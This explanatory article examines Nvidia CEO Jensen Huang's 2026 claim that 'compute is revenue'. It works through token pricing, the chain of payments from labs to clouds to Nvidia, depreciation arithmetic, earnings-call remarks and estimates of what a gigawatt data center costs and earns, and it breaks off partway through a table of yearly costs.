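# Jensen Huang's claim that "compute is revenue": what it means and for whom it holds

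## Data centers, tokens and who pays whom

On 26 August 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said of artificial intelligence: "Its tokens are productive and profitable. Now, compute is revenue." The remark appeared in Nvidia's press release on its results for the quarter ended 26 July (Nvidia, 2026). Compute is the capacity to run AI calculations, which requires chips, networks, buildings and power. A token is a small piece of text or other data that an AI model reads or produces, and AI companies usually charge for their models by the token. Huang's claim is that a company with more compute will earn more money because it can make and sell more tokens. But several kinds of company stand between the chip and the person who finally pays for the token, and a chip that brings in income for one of them is an expense for the next.

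Nvidia, founded in California in 1993, designs graphics processing units (GPUs). It first sold these chips for video games, and they now do much of the world's AI computation. Data centers brought in $107.6 billion of the $115.8 billion in revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter ended 25 October 2026. Huang co-founded the company and has led it ever since, apart from a break in November 2026. *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he resigned and that the board reinstated him less than two weeks later.

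### How a model makes tokens

Before a language model processes a sentence, software splits it into tokens and replaces each token with a number. Illinois Tech's *Talking Tokens in Artificial Intelligence* gives the example "I love pizza!", which might become four tokens (the three words and the exclamation mark) or five, if the software splits "pizza" into "piz" and "za". Common words are often single tokens, while rarer words are split into several, according to Turing Post. A thousand tokens make roughly 750 English words, according to *Tokens Explained* (2026), a guide from the software vendor SentiSight.ai.

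The chips then go through two phases, which Nvidia's *What Is AI Inference?* calls prefill and decode. In prefill, they can process all the tokens in the user's prompt together, because the whole prompt is already available. In decode, they produce the answer one token at a time. The model calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the calculation runs again for the next token. A 750-word answer takes about a thousand of these runs.

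A common rule of thumb is that one run of a model takes two arithmetic operations for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token therefore needs about 200 billion operations for every token, and 200 trillion for the 750-word answer. (Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, which reduces the number of operations.) This work occupies chips for some fraction of a second and uses electricity. Unlike an extra copy of ordinary software such as a word processor, which costs its maker next to nothing, each extra answer from a model takes about as much computing as the last one of the same length.

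Operators lower the cost by processing many customers' requests together on the same chips, which then fetch the model's parameters from memory once for all of them. A token therefore costs less to produce on a busy machine than on a half-empty one. Prices also reflect the two phases. *Tokens Explained* puts the price of output tokens at three to five times that of input tokens with most providers, as one would expect if the model has to produce its answer one token at a time.

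The number of tokens per task has also been rising. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Huang estimated that an AI agent, a model that plans and uses tools over many steps, needs 15 to 100 times as much compute as a person using the model directly. He sells the chips and didn't explain how he reached the figure. Still, an agent that makes a plan, runs a program, reads the result and tries again will use far more tokens than a chatbot that answers once.

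### Training earns nothing by itself

Everything so far describes inference, the running of a finished model to answer requests. In training, which comes first, chips pass enormous quantities of text through the model and gradually adjust its parameters to improve its predictions. Training also processes tokens, but nobody buys them. On the August call, Huang divided the life of an AI model into four phases: preparing the data, pretraining, post-training (further training that shapes how the model behaves) and inference. Customers pay only for inference, so a company has to recover its spending on the other three phases through inference later, and a training run that produces a poor model may never earn anything.

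The split between training and inference therefore matters a good deal for Huang's claim. In his letter in Nvidia's (2026) annual review for shareholders, Huang says inference has overtaken training as the dominant workload, but he does not give the proportions. He also calls data centers "AI factories" that turn energy into tokens, and compares tokens priced in dollars per million with electricity priced in dollars per kilowatt-hour.

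The comparison with a power plant is useful up to a point. Kilowatt-hours are interchangeable, so anyone with a power plant has something to sell, but a token's value depends on the model that produced it, and most owners of AI data centers do not own a model that people will pay much for. They can rent out time on their machines instead. For a company in that business, the distinction between training and inference nearly disappears, since an hour of chip time earns the same rent whether the tenant uses it to train a model or to answer customers. During a training run, compute is therefore revenue for the data center's owner but only a cost for the tenant.

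### Following a dollar

Suppose a law firm pays a frontier lab, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that builds the most capable models, a dollar for tokens. To run those models, the lab pays a cloud company, say, 60 cents for chip time, usually priced by the GPU-hour (one chip for one hour). The cloud company bought its machines from Nvidia, and perhaps 30 of the 60 cents go towards recovering what it spent on them. The rest covers electricity, buildings, staff, interest and profit. These amounts are invented, but the order of the payments is real.

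| Party | What it sells | Whose payments are its revenue | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | Its own goods or services | Its customers' | Tokens |
| Lab | Tokens, singly or by subscription | Businesses' and consumers' | Chip time |
| Cloud | Chip time | The lab's | Chips and complete systems |
| Nvidia | Chips and complete systems | The cloud's | Manufacturing, memory and other parts |

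The lab, the cloud and Nvidia have combined revenue of $1.90 in this example, but only $1 of it came from outside the three companies. This happens in any supply chain and isn't improper, but it means that growing revenue at all three companies is weaker evidence of demand than it looks. The law firm's payment supports the others, and it will continue only if the tokens save the firm money or bring in work.

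The cloud company has to buy the machines before anyone can rent them, and the lab has to rent them for training before it has a model to sell, so at first the money must come from somewhere other than customers. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said on the August call that venture capital funds had put more than $400 billion into AI in the first half of 2026 and that roughly 70% of such funding goes on compute. That would be about $280 billion. When a lab pays its cloud bill with investors' money, the cloud company earns real revenue, and so does Nvidia if the cloud company orders more machines as a result, even if nobody has bought a token yet.

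Real companies fit the table less neatly. Google both rents out chips and builds frontier models, so it belongs in two rows. Nvidia counts server makers among its direct customers in the *Business* chapter of its annual filing, which puts another firm between Nvidia and some of the clouds. There are two main kinds of cloud. Hyperscalers are the few very large operators, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and neoclouds are newer companies, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rent out AI chips. Kress said that hyperscalers also buy capacity from neoclouds to supplement their own. When a hyperscaler rents that capacity on to a lab, the same hour on the same chip produces rental revenue for both the neocloud and the hyperscaler.

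### A $100 machine in two sets of accounts

The sale of a machine looks very different to the seller and the buyer. A cloud company might buy one for $100, expect it to last five years and rent it out for $30 a year. This example leaves out electricity and all other costs for now.

The $100 is capital expenditure, meaning spending on something that lasts. Kress expected the five largest hyperscalers' capital expenditure to reach nearly $800 billion in 2026. Under accounting rules, the buyer can't charge the full $100 against its profit in the first year and instead spreads it over the machine's assumed useful life, here $20 a year for five years. This yearly charge is called depreciation. Rent of $30 less depreciation of $20 leaves a gross profit of $10. Gross margin is gross profit as a share of revenue, here 33%.

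The seller, by contrast, records $100 of revenue as soon as it hands over the machine, and no more until it sells another.

| Year | Seller's revenue | Buyer's rent | Buyer's depreciation | Buyer's gross profit | Buyer's cash to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $30 | $20 | $10 | −$70 |
| 2 | 0 | $30 | $20 | $10 | −$40 |
| 3 | 0 | $30 | $20 | $10 | −$10 |
| 4 | 0 | $30 | $20 | $10 | +$20 |
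| 5 | 0 | $30 | $20 | $10 | +$50 |

In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $96.2 billion and the direct cost of what it sold was $24.1 billion, a gross margin of 75%. At that margin, the seller of the $100 machine makes $75 of gross profit in the first year. The buyer makes $10 that year and takes three years and four months to get its money back.

Nvidia may collect cash from a sale after it records the revenue. In that July quarter, its net income was $59.7 billion, but its operations brought in only $24.1 billion of cash. The largest reason for the gap was a $22.3 billion increase in customers' unpaid bills. Kress attributed the slower collection to longer payment terms for large orders from certain customers with strong credit ratings.

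The buyer's $10 profit could easily shrink. Spending $4 a year on power and staff would cut it to $6. Lower utilization, the share of available time for which the machine is rented or at work, would also reduce it, because depreciation stays at $20 whether or not the machine is in use. The $30 in rent assumed a tenant all year. If power and staff are left out again, 80% utilization brings in $24 and leaves a profit of $4, so losing a fifth of the rent removes more than half of the profit. At two-thirds utilization, the profit is zero.

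Kress said that Nvidia's compute was "fully utilized across every cloud we serve". If that is right, the cloud companies do not have a problem with idle chips at present, but the labs that rent from them may. A lab that has rented a chip for the year pays for it even on nights when few customers send requests, so the lab bears the expense of those idle hours instead of the cloud company.

The five-year life is a forecast. If better machines come out and nobody wants this one at any price after three years, the buyer will have collected $90 on an outlay of $100. It will have reported a $10 profit in each of those three years, followed by a $40 loss when it writes off the part of the cost that it had not yet charged. Nvidia has given reasons both to expect this and to doubt it. Kress told investors that its new Vera Rubin systems make tokens at one thirty-fifth of the cost of the previous generation,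 Grace Blackwell Ultra. If that holds outside Nvidia's tests, the older machines are unlikely to keep their rents once the new ones are plentiful. But Huang argues in his letter to shareholders that continual improvements to Nvidia's software make old machines faster and extend their useful lives. Customers will also go on renting the old systems while they cannot get enough of the new ones.

Growth makes the two sets of accounts diverge further. If the buyer adds two machines in the second year and four in the third, the rent it collects rises from $30 to $90 to $210, and its gross profit from $10 to $30 to $70. Over the same three years it spends $70, then $110, then $190 more than it takes in. Its profit and its cash shortfall are both rising, and both figures are correct. The company has to cover the shortfall from savings, by borrowing or by selling shares. The seller's revenue over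 those years is $100, $200 and $400. If the buyer then stops at seven machines, it still collects $210 in the fourth year, for the first time with no new machines to pay for, and the seller's revenue from it drops to zero.

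## What Huang said in August 2026 and how the phrase developed

The seller in that example depends on its customers' next orders, and analysts have repeatedly asked Nvidia how long its own customers can keep ordering. Huang developed his phrase largely in his answers. He used an early form of it, "compute is revenues", in February 2026, when an analyst asked whether the cloud companies could go on raising their spending. The ideas behind it come from his earlier speeches about "AI factories", in which he was mostly giving customers reasons to buy Nvidia's newest chips.

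### AI factories and tokens per watt

Huang was already calling data centers "AI factories" in March 2022, when Nvidia announced its Hopper generation of chips. At the time he described their product as intelligence. By 2025 he was describing it as tokens, which, unlike intelligence, can be counted and have list prices.

In March 2025 Huang built much of his keynote at GTC, Nvidia's annual conference, around selling them. Lockwood (2025), in *GTC 2025 recap*, describes ninety minutes that led up to inference on the GB200 NVL72, a cabinet-sized system from Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. Lockwood did not recall Huang mentioning training on the new machine. He took the message to be that tokens equal revenue, so anyone who bought enough of the latest GPUs could "print money", but he thought some of Huang's conclusions rested on "shaky foundations".

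One of Huang's examples compared two data centers with 100 megawatts of power each. According to LTIMindtree's *Inside the NVIDIA GTC 2025 Keynote*, a summary by an IT services company, 45,000 Hopper GPUs would generate 300 million tokens, and 85,000 Blackwell GPUs would generate 12 billion, or 40 times as many. The owner would earn 40 times as much only if the price of a token stayed the same, but Nvidia also sells the new machines to the owner's competitors, which could lower the price. If competition cut the price by nine-tenths, revenue would rise only fourfold, though that might still justify buying the new machines.

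At GTC, and again in Taiwan two months later, Huang summed up the case with the slogan "The more you buy, the more you make", which Nvidia quotes in its account of the Taiwan speech. For years he had said "the more you buy, the more you save", presenting a GPU as a cheaper way to do work the customer already had. The new slogan presented it as a source of income.

Kress gave investors a more careful version in August 2025. Nvidia's latest systems promised ten times as many tokens per watt as Hopper, she said, and this translated to revenue because data centers are short of power. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. A site with a 100-megawatt supply can't run more than 100 megawatts of equipment, so once the site is full, its owner can raise output only by getting more tokens out of each watt. The income of such a site is a product of four numbers:

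income per hour = power in kilowatts × tokens per kilowatt-hour × share of tokens sold × price per token

Kress's argument concerns tokens per kilowatt-hour, as does Huang's statement on Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that performance per watt translates "absolutely directly to your revenues". (Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so it held this call in November 2025.) Huang left out the price and the share sold, though he had little reason to worry about the share sold at the time, since Kress told the same investors that the clouds were sold out and that even GPUs Nvidia had shipped six years earlier were fully utilized.

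Investors were more worried about where the money would come from. Huang opened his remarks on that call by disagreeing with "a lot of talk about an AI bubble". Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, then asked about Nvidia's estimate that the world would be spending $3 trillion to $4 trillion a year on AI infrastructure by 2030, and how much of that would depend on financing from suppliers. Huang replied that customers' financing was up to them, though nine months later Nvidia was helping to finance some of them. He added that hundreds of billions of dollars of the spending would go toward moving existing work, such as search and advertising, to GPUs, and that customers could pay for this out of their cash flow.

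### "Compute equals revenues"

Arya returned to the subject on Nvidia's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), on 25 February. He asked how confident Huang was that the biggest cloud companies could keep increasing their capital expenditure, which was approaching $700 billion for the year and reducing their cash flow. Huang said he was confident that their cash flow would grow, because "in this new world of AI, compute is revenues". He explained that companies need compute to generate tokens and need tokens to grow revenue, and concluded that "compute equals revenues".

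Huang showed that an AI company needs compute to earn anything, but it doesn't follow that more compute will bring in more revenue. That happens only if the company has more demand than it can serve, just as a second oven increases a bakery's sales only if the bakery has been running out of bread.

Later in the call he described the relationship in other ways. Answering a question about Nvidia's software, he extended his argument about power to money, saying that because every token has a price, tokens per watt become dollars per watt. In reply to the last question he said that compute "drives" revenues, and that the more of it Anthropic and OpenAI could bring online, "the faster their revenues will grow". He also said that AI's benefits to the world would ultimately have to generate revenue. In one call, then, he said that compute equals revenue, that revenue can't grow without compute,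 and that more compute makes revenue grow faster. These are different claims, and only the third is much use to a cloud company deciding whether to order more chips.

The press picked up the simplest version of the phrase. Gerut (2026) reported that Huang sees compute and revenue as "essentially the same thing", and a commentary in Fortune (2026) the next day singled out "compute equals revenues" as the important remark of the call.

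At GTC in March 2026 Huang turned the phrase into advice for managers. RCR Wireless' *Agents, inference and token economics* quotes him telling the audience that "your tokens are your commodity, and that compute is your revenue". He spoke in front of a chart that he expected every chief executive to study. It plotted how many tokens per second a data center produces from a fixed amount of power against how fast each user receives them. Processing many customers' requests together gets more tokens out of the same power, but each customer waits longer. Serving fewer at a time produces fewer tokens in total but gives faster answers, for which the operator can try to charge more. The same compute can therefore bring in quite different amounts of revenue, depending on what sort of tokens customers will pay for.

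Huang also applied the factory idea beyond the AI industry. On the February call he said he uses the term "AI factories" because every company will depend on AI software and so will produce tokens. His examples included makers of business software, which would sell AI agents along with their tools, and makers of self-driving cars, which would generate tokens both in data centers and inside the vehicle. In many of these cases, customers don't buy the tokens themselves. A carmaker, for example, earns money from cars, and its compute is a cost of making them, like steel.

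In May he extended the phrase to profit, telling analysts on Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that "Compute is revenues, compute is profit." His closing remarks already contained most of the argument he would make in August, that AI can do valuable work, tokens are profitable, and the companies that make models are therefore racing to produce more of them. Kress said that the cost of renting an H100, a Hopper chip, had risen 20% since the start of the year, and that of the still older A100 nearly 15%. Computers usually become cheaper to rent as they age, so these increases suggest that customers could not get enough new chips.

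### The August results and the shortage

On the call after the 26 August press release, Huang worded the claim slightly differently, saying that compute is "very profitable today" and "directly translates into increased revenues".

Alongside the claim, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion, up 106% from a year earlier, and data center revenue of $89.0 billion, up 117%. A little over half of the data center revenue, about $49 billion, came from hyperscalers. The other $40 billion came from neoclouds, industrial companies and other enterprises, and was growing faster. Nvidia forecast revenue of $108 billion for the next quarter.

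Kress then forecast that revenue would grow by approximately 70% in the following fiscal year, which runs to January 2028. Huang said the company had never before given a forecast for the whole of the following year. Customers wanted more than that, and Kress said their forecasts "point to our growth doubling next year". Her wording is ambiguous, since doubling growth is not the same as doubling revenue. Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley took her to mean that demand would grow by 100%, and Huang answered his question without correcting him.

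On Moore's reading, the shortfall is large. Suppose that Nvidia's revenue in each of the last two quarters of fiscal 2027 is the $108 billion it forecast in August for the first of them. The year's total would be about $394 billion. Growth of 70% would take the next year to about $670 billion, while a doubling would take it to about $788 billion. Customers would then want some $118 billion more than Nvidia expected to deliver, or 15% of what they asked for. (Revenue in the October quarter beat that forecast, so the gap in dollars could be larger.)

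Customers' forecasts are not firm orders, however, and a buyer who expects to receive only part of what it asks for has a reason to ask for too much. Nvidia can't easily tell how much of the $118 billion would disappear once chips became plentiful. It has nevertheless made large commitments to suppliers based on such demand, which according to Fortune rose from $50.3 billion to $95.2 billion in the three months to January 2026.

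Jim Schneider of Goldman Sachs asked Huang to rank the constraints on supply, but Huang declined, saying that the "entire supply chain is challenged". Huang had said earlier that companies now have to secure land, power and building shells two or three years ahead. Kress focused on memory chips, whose prices had risen more than Nvidia expected. She forecast that Nvidia's gross margin would drop from 75% to between 71% and 72% by the quarter ending in January 2027, then recover slightly as Nvidia's own price increases took effect. She expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028.

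The price increases complicate the 70% figure. It measures dollars, and if a system costs more, Nvidia's revenue can grow by 70% while the amount of compute it ships grows by less. Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein asked how much of the growth came from pricing. Huang replied with an account of which customers were buying and how much equipment Nvidia now sells for each data center, and did not say how much was due to higher prices. (Newer systems also do far more work per dollar, by Nvidia's measurements, so the amount of compute could just as well grow faster than revenue.)

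### Huang's three steps

The clearest statement of the argument came in reply to Ben Reitzes of Melius Research. He had asked what would happen to demand if AI systems began to improve themselves, or reached artificial general intelligence, usually understood as human-level ability at most kinds of intellectual work. Huang said demand would increase further, but called such milestones "kind of senseless at this point". Nvidia's transcript has him listing what he thought mattered more for the industry:

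1. AI is now doing productive and useful work.
2. It is generating profitable tokens.
3. With more compute, AI services could generate more profitable tokens and so make more profit.

Huang's main evidence that AI is useful was how quickly people are adopting it. He believed that most AI use had just become agentic, and he expected 400,000 or even 4 million agents, running all the time, to one day join Nvidia's roughly 40,000 employees. Paying customers are evidence that AI is useful, but a company can buy tokens for a year before it finds out whether they saved it money, so fast adoption shows more about what buyers expect than about what they have gained.

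Whether the claim about profit is true depends on which costs Huang was counting. He described the frontier labs' margins as "fantastic" but gave no figures. The lab in the law firm example had 40 cents of each dollar left after paying for chip time. It could still lose money overall if training its next model cost more than the total left over from all its sales.

Even if both claims are right, more compute might not bring more profit. Labs may profit from the tokens they sell now because they serve the customers who will pay the most. The profit from expanding depends on who would buy the additional tokens and at what price. Suppose a lab sells 100 batches of tokens a day for $1 each, with chip time costing 60 cents a batch, and then rents enough chips to make 20 more.

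| What happens to the extra 20 batches | Revenue | Chip costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab has not rented the chips yet | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| Waiting customers buy them at $1 | $120 | $72 | $48 |
| The lab cuts its price to 85 cents for everyone to sell them | $102 | $72 | $30 |
| Nobody buys them | $100 | $72 | $28 |

The lab's tokens were profitable before it expanded, but in two of the three outcomes it would have done better not to expand. With the price cut, revenue rises but profit falls, so the lab could truthfully say that more compute had brought it more revenue.

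Huang said that more compute would mean more profit "for all of the services", which is harder to achieve than more profit for one. A single lab that expands may find plenty of customers at the current price, but if every lab expands in the same year, they have to find buyers for all the new tokens at once, and one of them is more likely to cut prices.

Kress made a related argument about the frontier labs, saying that their growth is limited by compute rather than by technology or customer demand, and that more compute means "more intelligence, more users, and more revenue". Huang's third step is about making more of a product that already sells. Kress's mention of intelligence adds training, in which a lab uses more chips to make a better model that attracts more users. That is a slower and less certain route to revenue than selling more tokens from an existing model.

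She also gave a reason for the labs' shortage that has little to do with chip supply. The labs are growing faster than their "balance sheets and credit profiles can support", so they can't secure enough data centers on their own, and Nvidia has begun to back some of them financially. But if lenders were sure that compute would turn into revenue, the labs should have little trouble borrowing to pay for it. The lenders may be too cautious, as Kress evidently believes, or they may doubt that the revenue will last as long as the loan.

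### What "compute is revenue" can mean

As an accounting statement, the phrase is false for anyone who buys compute. As with the $100 machine, the buyer spends the money at once and gets it back only if someone rents the compute. Huang's wording also counts against this interpretation, because he said "now", and an accounting identity would always have been true.

Huang was clearly applying the phrase to Nvidia's customers. He said on the August call that when the hyperscalers install Nvidia's machines, "their revenues go up". The phrase is also true of Nvidia itself, but only trivially, because its business is selling compute.

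The remaining interpretation is that while compute is scarce, a company that gets more of it will earn more as a result. The August transcript supports this interpretation best. Huang put the third step as a conditional ("if we had more compute") and described the labs as limited only by compute, and both he and Kress repeatedly returned to the shortage. It is also the interpretation that the evidence supports, at least for mid-2026. Rents for old chips had been rising and, by Kress's account, every cloud company was using all of its Nvidia chips. These reports come from the seller, but a cloud company with idle machines would soon order fewer chips, which would show that the reports were wrong.

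Kress cited the hyperscalers' results as further support, saying that their revenue growth accelerated and their margins expanded as new GPUs came online. The results would look much the same whether compute caused revenue or companies bought more GPUs to meet fast-growing demand. A better test would compare companies with similar demand, some of which received their chips late.

Huang and Kress also forecast that these conditions will last, but the transcripts give much less support for this. Huang said in February that the industry would be building out capacity "from this point forward". Kress's forecast of a shortage runs only to January 2028. A machine delivered on the day of the August call, with an assumed life of five years, has to bring in revenue until August 2031, so her forecast covers about 17 of its 60 months, and fewer for a machine that arrives later. Customers may well want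 even more compute in 2030 than they do now. But a buyer who orders because "compute is revenue" is relying on these conditions to last longer than Kress forecast, whether or not Huang had that in mind when he said "now".

The claim about cause and effect holds only under certain conditions. The most obvious is unmet demand, meaning that some customers would buy more tokens or chip time at roughly today's price. The source of their money also matters, because a lab spending its investors' money can want a great deal of compute for as long as the investors keep funding it.

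The price also has to cover the cost of running the machine. The $100 machine in the earlier example has $20 a year of depreciation and costs $4 a year for power and staff. If its rent fell from $30 to $10 a year, the owner would still be better off running it than switching it off, because $10 is more than $4. The owner would have revenue but would lose $14 a year. Compute would still be revenue, but Huang's addition from May, that compute is profit, would be false. To justify buying another machine, the rent has to cover the purchase price as well.

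A customer earns nothing from a new system until it has a building with power, cooling and network connections. Sites take two or three years to secure, so a company can own compute that depreciates without earning revenue. A power shortage delays the customer's income from new machines, but it also limits how much capacity competitors can add, which helps keep prices up for anyone whose data center is already running.

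### First reactions

Investors reacted mainly to the growth forecast. Analysts had expected Nvidia's revenue to grow by 44% in fiscal 2028, according to *Nvidia doubles quarterly revenue to $96 billion* (Gerut, 2026). After a slight fall, the shares rose by more than 5% in after-hours trading as the executives spoke. Gerut quoted Huang's new sentence without comment.

*Nvidia doubles its revenue as demand for AI chips accelerate* (Wheatley, 2026) gave more space to the doubts. Nvidia's shares had closed that day up only 13% for the year, slightly ahead of the Nasdaq index, although its quarterly profit had more than doubled in a year. Wheatley attributed this partly to fear of a bubble, particularly the concern that Nvidia has kept growing only because it invests in AI companies that then spend the money on its chips. Kress had raised this objection herself on the call, saying that "some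 will call this circular financing" and that Nvidia saw it differently. Jacob Bourne, an analyst at the research firm eMarketer, told Wheatley that even extraordinary growth can fail to satisfy investors as they look harder at AI spending and how companies finance it.

Competition was another worry. Google is promoting its own AI chips as an alternative to Nvidia's, and Arya pointed out on the August call that OpenAI and Anthropic, in which Nvidia has invested, are also designing chips. Days earlier, OpenAI had said that its chip, Jalapeño, was better than Nvidia's Blackwell. Huang answered that such chips are built for inference in one cloud or service, whereas Nvidia's run every kind of AI work in any cloud. He said he fully expected the labs to remain customers. If they don't, companies that own compute could keep earning money from it while Nvidia supplies less of it.

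## One gigawatt of data center: from chips to tokens to income

The AI industry measures its largest data centers by the power they can draw, in gigawatts. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Huang and others have given enough figures to estimate what a site of that size costs and what it could earn by selling tokens or renting out its chips.

### The factory formula

For an owner who sells tokens, the earlier formula for a site's hourly income can be rewritten for a whole year:

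yearly income = megawatts × tokens per second per megawatt × seconds in a year × utilization × price per token

The number of megawatts is fixed. Huang said in his March 2026 GTC keynote that "a one gigawatt factory will never become two," according to Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026). Tokens per second per megawatt, usually called throughput, depends on the chips, the model, the software and how fast each customer wants an answer. A year has 31.5 million seconds. Utilization here means the share of the site's possible output that customers buy. It stays below 100% because people send fewer requests at night and machines break down.

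*Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI hardware, analyzes early throughput figures from a cabinet of 72 Vera Rubin GPUs that CoreWeave tested. Running DeepSeek R1, an openly available model, and sending each user 300 tokens per second, the cabinet produced 96,446 output tokens per second per megawatt. At that rate, a gigawatt would produce about 3 quadrillion (3 million billion) tokens a year. If customers bought all of them, each dollar in the price per million tokens would bring in about $3 billion a year. At $6 per million tokens and 60% utilization, the site would take in about $11 billion a year.

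This calculation leaves out income from input tokens. CoreWeave's test requests had about 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens, and customers pay for both. If an input token costs a quarter as much as an output token, input brings in twice as much as output, and the $11 billion becomes $33 billion. Estimates of what a gigawatt can earn may therefore differ by a factor of three depending only on whether they include input tokens.

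### Speed against volume

Huang's chart at GTC in March 2026 plotted a data center's total output against the speed at which each user receives tokens, which the industry calls interactivity. In a post for developers, Nvidia distinguishes two ways to measure this speed. One starts timing when the first token of the answer arrives. The other starts when the user sends the request, so it includes the wait for the first token.

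At 50 tokens per second, a chatbot already writes faster than people can read. But an agent that writes 60,000 tokens during a task needs 20 minutes at that speed and less than three and a half at 300 tokens per second, and a programmer waiting for it may well pay extra for the faster speed. In an interview reported in 龙's *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*, SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, gave two examples of labs selling speed: the fast mode of Anthropic's coding tool, which costs much more than the normal one, and OpenAI's priority queue.

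In the CoreWeave figures, raising the speed for each user from 300 to 350 tokens per second cut throughput from 96,446 to 70,703 tokens per second per megawatt. To earn the same amount, the operator would have to charge 36% more per token for a 17% increase in speed. Ibarra and colleagues put the owner's cost at the higher speed at $4.18 per million output tokens.

Huang's keynote included a possible price list in which the slowest service would be free and faster ones would cost $3, $6 and $45 per million tokens, with perhaps a $150 service one day. The more expensive services would also run larger models and accept longer inputs. At those prices, a megawatt that makes $45 tokens earns more than one that makes $3 tokens if it produces more than a fifteenth as many. Huang then divided a gigawatt equally among a free, a medium, a high and a premium service and concluded that Vera Rubin would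 bring in five times as much revenue as Blackwell. He called the example simplistic. It uses the same prices for both machines and assumes that a quarter of the site's power can go to premium tokens without running out of buyers.

Demand for the most expensive tokens is the hardest to judge. Huang imagined a researcher who uses 50 million tokens a day at $150 per million, and said that for a research team this was "not even a thing". One researcher's tokens would cost $7,500 a day, or almost $1.9 million over 250 working days. Some companies would pay that, but it is several times what most researchers earn.

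### Thirty times the throughput

On the August call, Kress said that Vera Rubin delivers 30 times the throughput per megawatt of Grace Blackwell Ultra (GB300), as well as the 35-fold cut in cost per token. If the 30-fold gain held for everything a data center does, replacing the old machines would affect its income far more than any plausible change in the other terms of the formula.

The figures come from Nvidia's own tests. According to Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, the company replayed recordings of real coding agents at work, using the model DeepSeek V4 Pro. SemiAnalysis designed the test but had not yet reviewed the results. The announcement says "up to" 30 times, and Nvidia's developer post specifies that this is at 160 tokens per second per user. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Delivers Up to 30x Higher Agentic AI Throughput* adds that the older Blackwell never reached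 180 in this test, while Vera Rubin reached about 280. Nvidia therefore compared them near Blackwell's limit, where a small increase in speed greatly reduces its throughput. At 200 tokens per second, the ratio would have been infinite because Blackwell could not run that fast.

The two figures are also hard to reconcile. A Vera Rubin site costs more per megawatt than a Blackwell one, so the cost of a token should fall by less than throughput rises. Nvidia claims it falls by more and doesn't explain why in the announcement.

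No fully independent measurement exists yet. The closest is a test by CoreWeave, a customer that Nvidia helped to build up. CoreWeave reported that the new machine had ten times the throughput per megawatt of GB200, the earlier version of Blackwell. Ibarra and colleagues pointed out that this comparison used Blackwell's performance in 2025, before a year of software improvements. When they repeated it with Blackwell results from July 2026, most of the advantage disappeared.

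| Who measured Vera Rubin | Compared with | Speed per user (tokens per second) | Gain in throughput per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | GB300 | 160 | up to 30 times |
| CoreWeave | GB200 with 2025 software | about 150 | 10 times |
| CoreWeave, re-analyzed by Ibarra and colleagues | GB300 with July 2026 software | up to 100 | about 2 times |
| The same | The same | about 200 | about 4 times |
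| The same | The same | 300 | 5.4 times |

Ibarra and colleagues had not verified CoreWeave's numbers, which came from a pre-production machine, and they expect Vera Rubin to improve as its software matures. The lower rows don't refute Nvidia's claim, because CoreWeave sent the model short, single requests. A coding agent builds up a long history that the chips have to keep in memory, and Vera Rubin has more and faster memory, so it could be 30 times better at that work and only twice as good at answering short questions.

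But the owner's income depends on the gain at the speeds customers buy. Ibarra and colleagues describe 150 tokens per second as about 50% faster than the fast modes of today's frontier models, which puts those modes at around 100. In CoreWeave's test, the gain at that speed is about twofold. Huang's own estimate of five times the revenue, for a site with a mix of services, also seems a much better guide than 30 times.

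### What a gigawatt costs

Huang said on the August call that a gigawatt of data center now costs about $60 billion, up from $30 billion about five years earlier. Nvidia's share has grown faster than the total. By his and Kress's figures, the company could take in $18 billion per gigawatt with Hopper, $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin, partly because it now sells more of the equipment, including processors and several kinds of networking. Aaron Rakers of Wells Fargo asked whether $60 billion or $80 billion would come next. Huang said the figure would keep rising and that the ideal would be "infinity per gigawatt".

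If power is the scarce input, it makes sense to use the most productive equipment for every megawatt, even if it is expensive. But productivity has to rise faster than the price. Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt rises by 60% from Blackwell to Vera Rubin. If throughput per gigawatt doubles, the cost of Nvidia's equipment per token falls by 20%. With five times the throughput it falls by 68%, and with 30 times by 95%.

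Huang's estimates of the total cost vary. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing*, he put a gigawatt at $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $15 billion to $17 billion for land, power and the building. At the Computex trade show, he said "50 60 going to a hundred billion dollars", as quoted in CEOInterviews' *Jensen Huang on AI infrastructure economics*. In the March keynote, he said that even an empty gigawatt site costs about $40 billion over 15 years. He may have been including interest and electricity, which could explain why this is so much more than $17 billion. Repaying a $20 billion loan at 7% over 15 years would cost about $33 billion, and electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour would add about $8 billion.

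### Renting out the gigawatt

For an owner that rents out its chips, income per gigawatt depends on the rent for a GPU-hour and the number of GPUs in a gigawatt. Nvidia has secured the land and power for a campus at Portsmouth, Ohio, which OpenAI is to use. Kress said its first 4.25 gigawatts would hold about 1.5 million GPUs in each generation of equipment. That is about 353,000 per gigawatt. At $60 billion per gigawatt, each GPU costs about $170,000, including its share of the networking, building and power supply.

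A year has 8,760 hours, so the one-gigawatt data center has about 3.1 billion GPU-hours to rent out. If every chip is rented all year at an assumed $4 an hour, it takes in $12.4 billion before costs.

| Yearly cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's equipment | $40 billion, spread over 5 years | $8.0 billion |
| Building, power supply and the rest | $20 billion, spread over 20 years | $1.0 billion |
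| Electricity | One gigawatt, day and night, at $60 per megawatt-hour | $0.5 billion |
| Capital | 7% a year on the full $60 billion | $4.2 billion |
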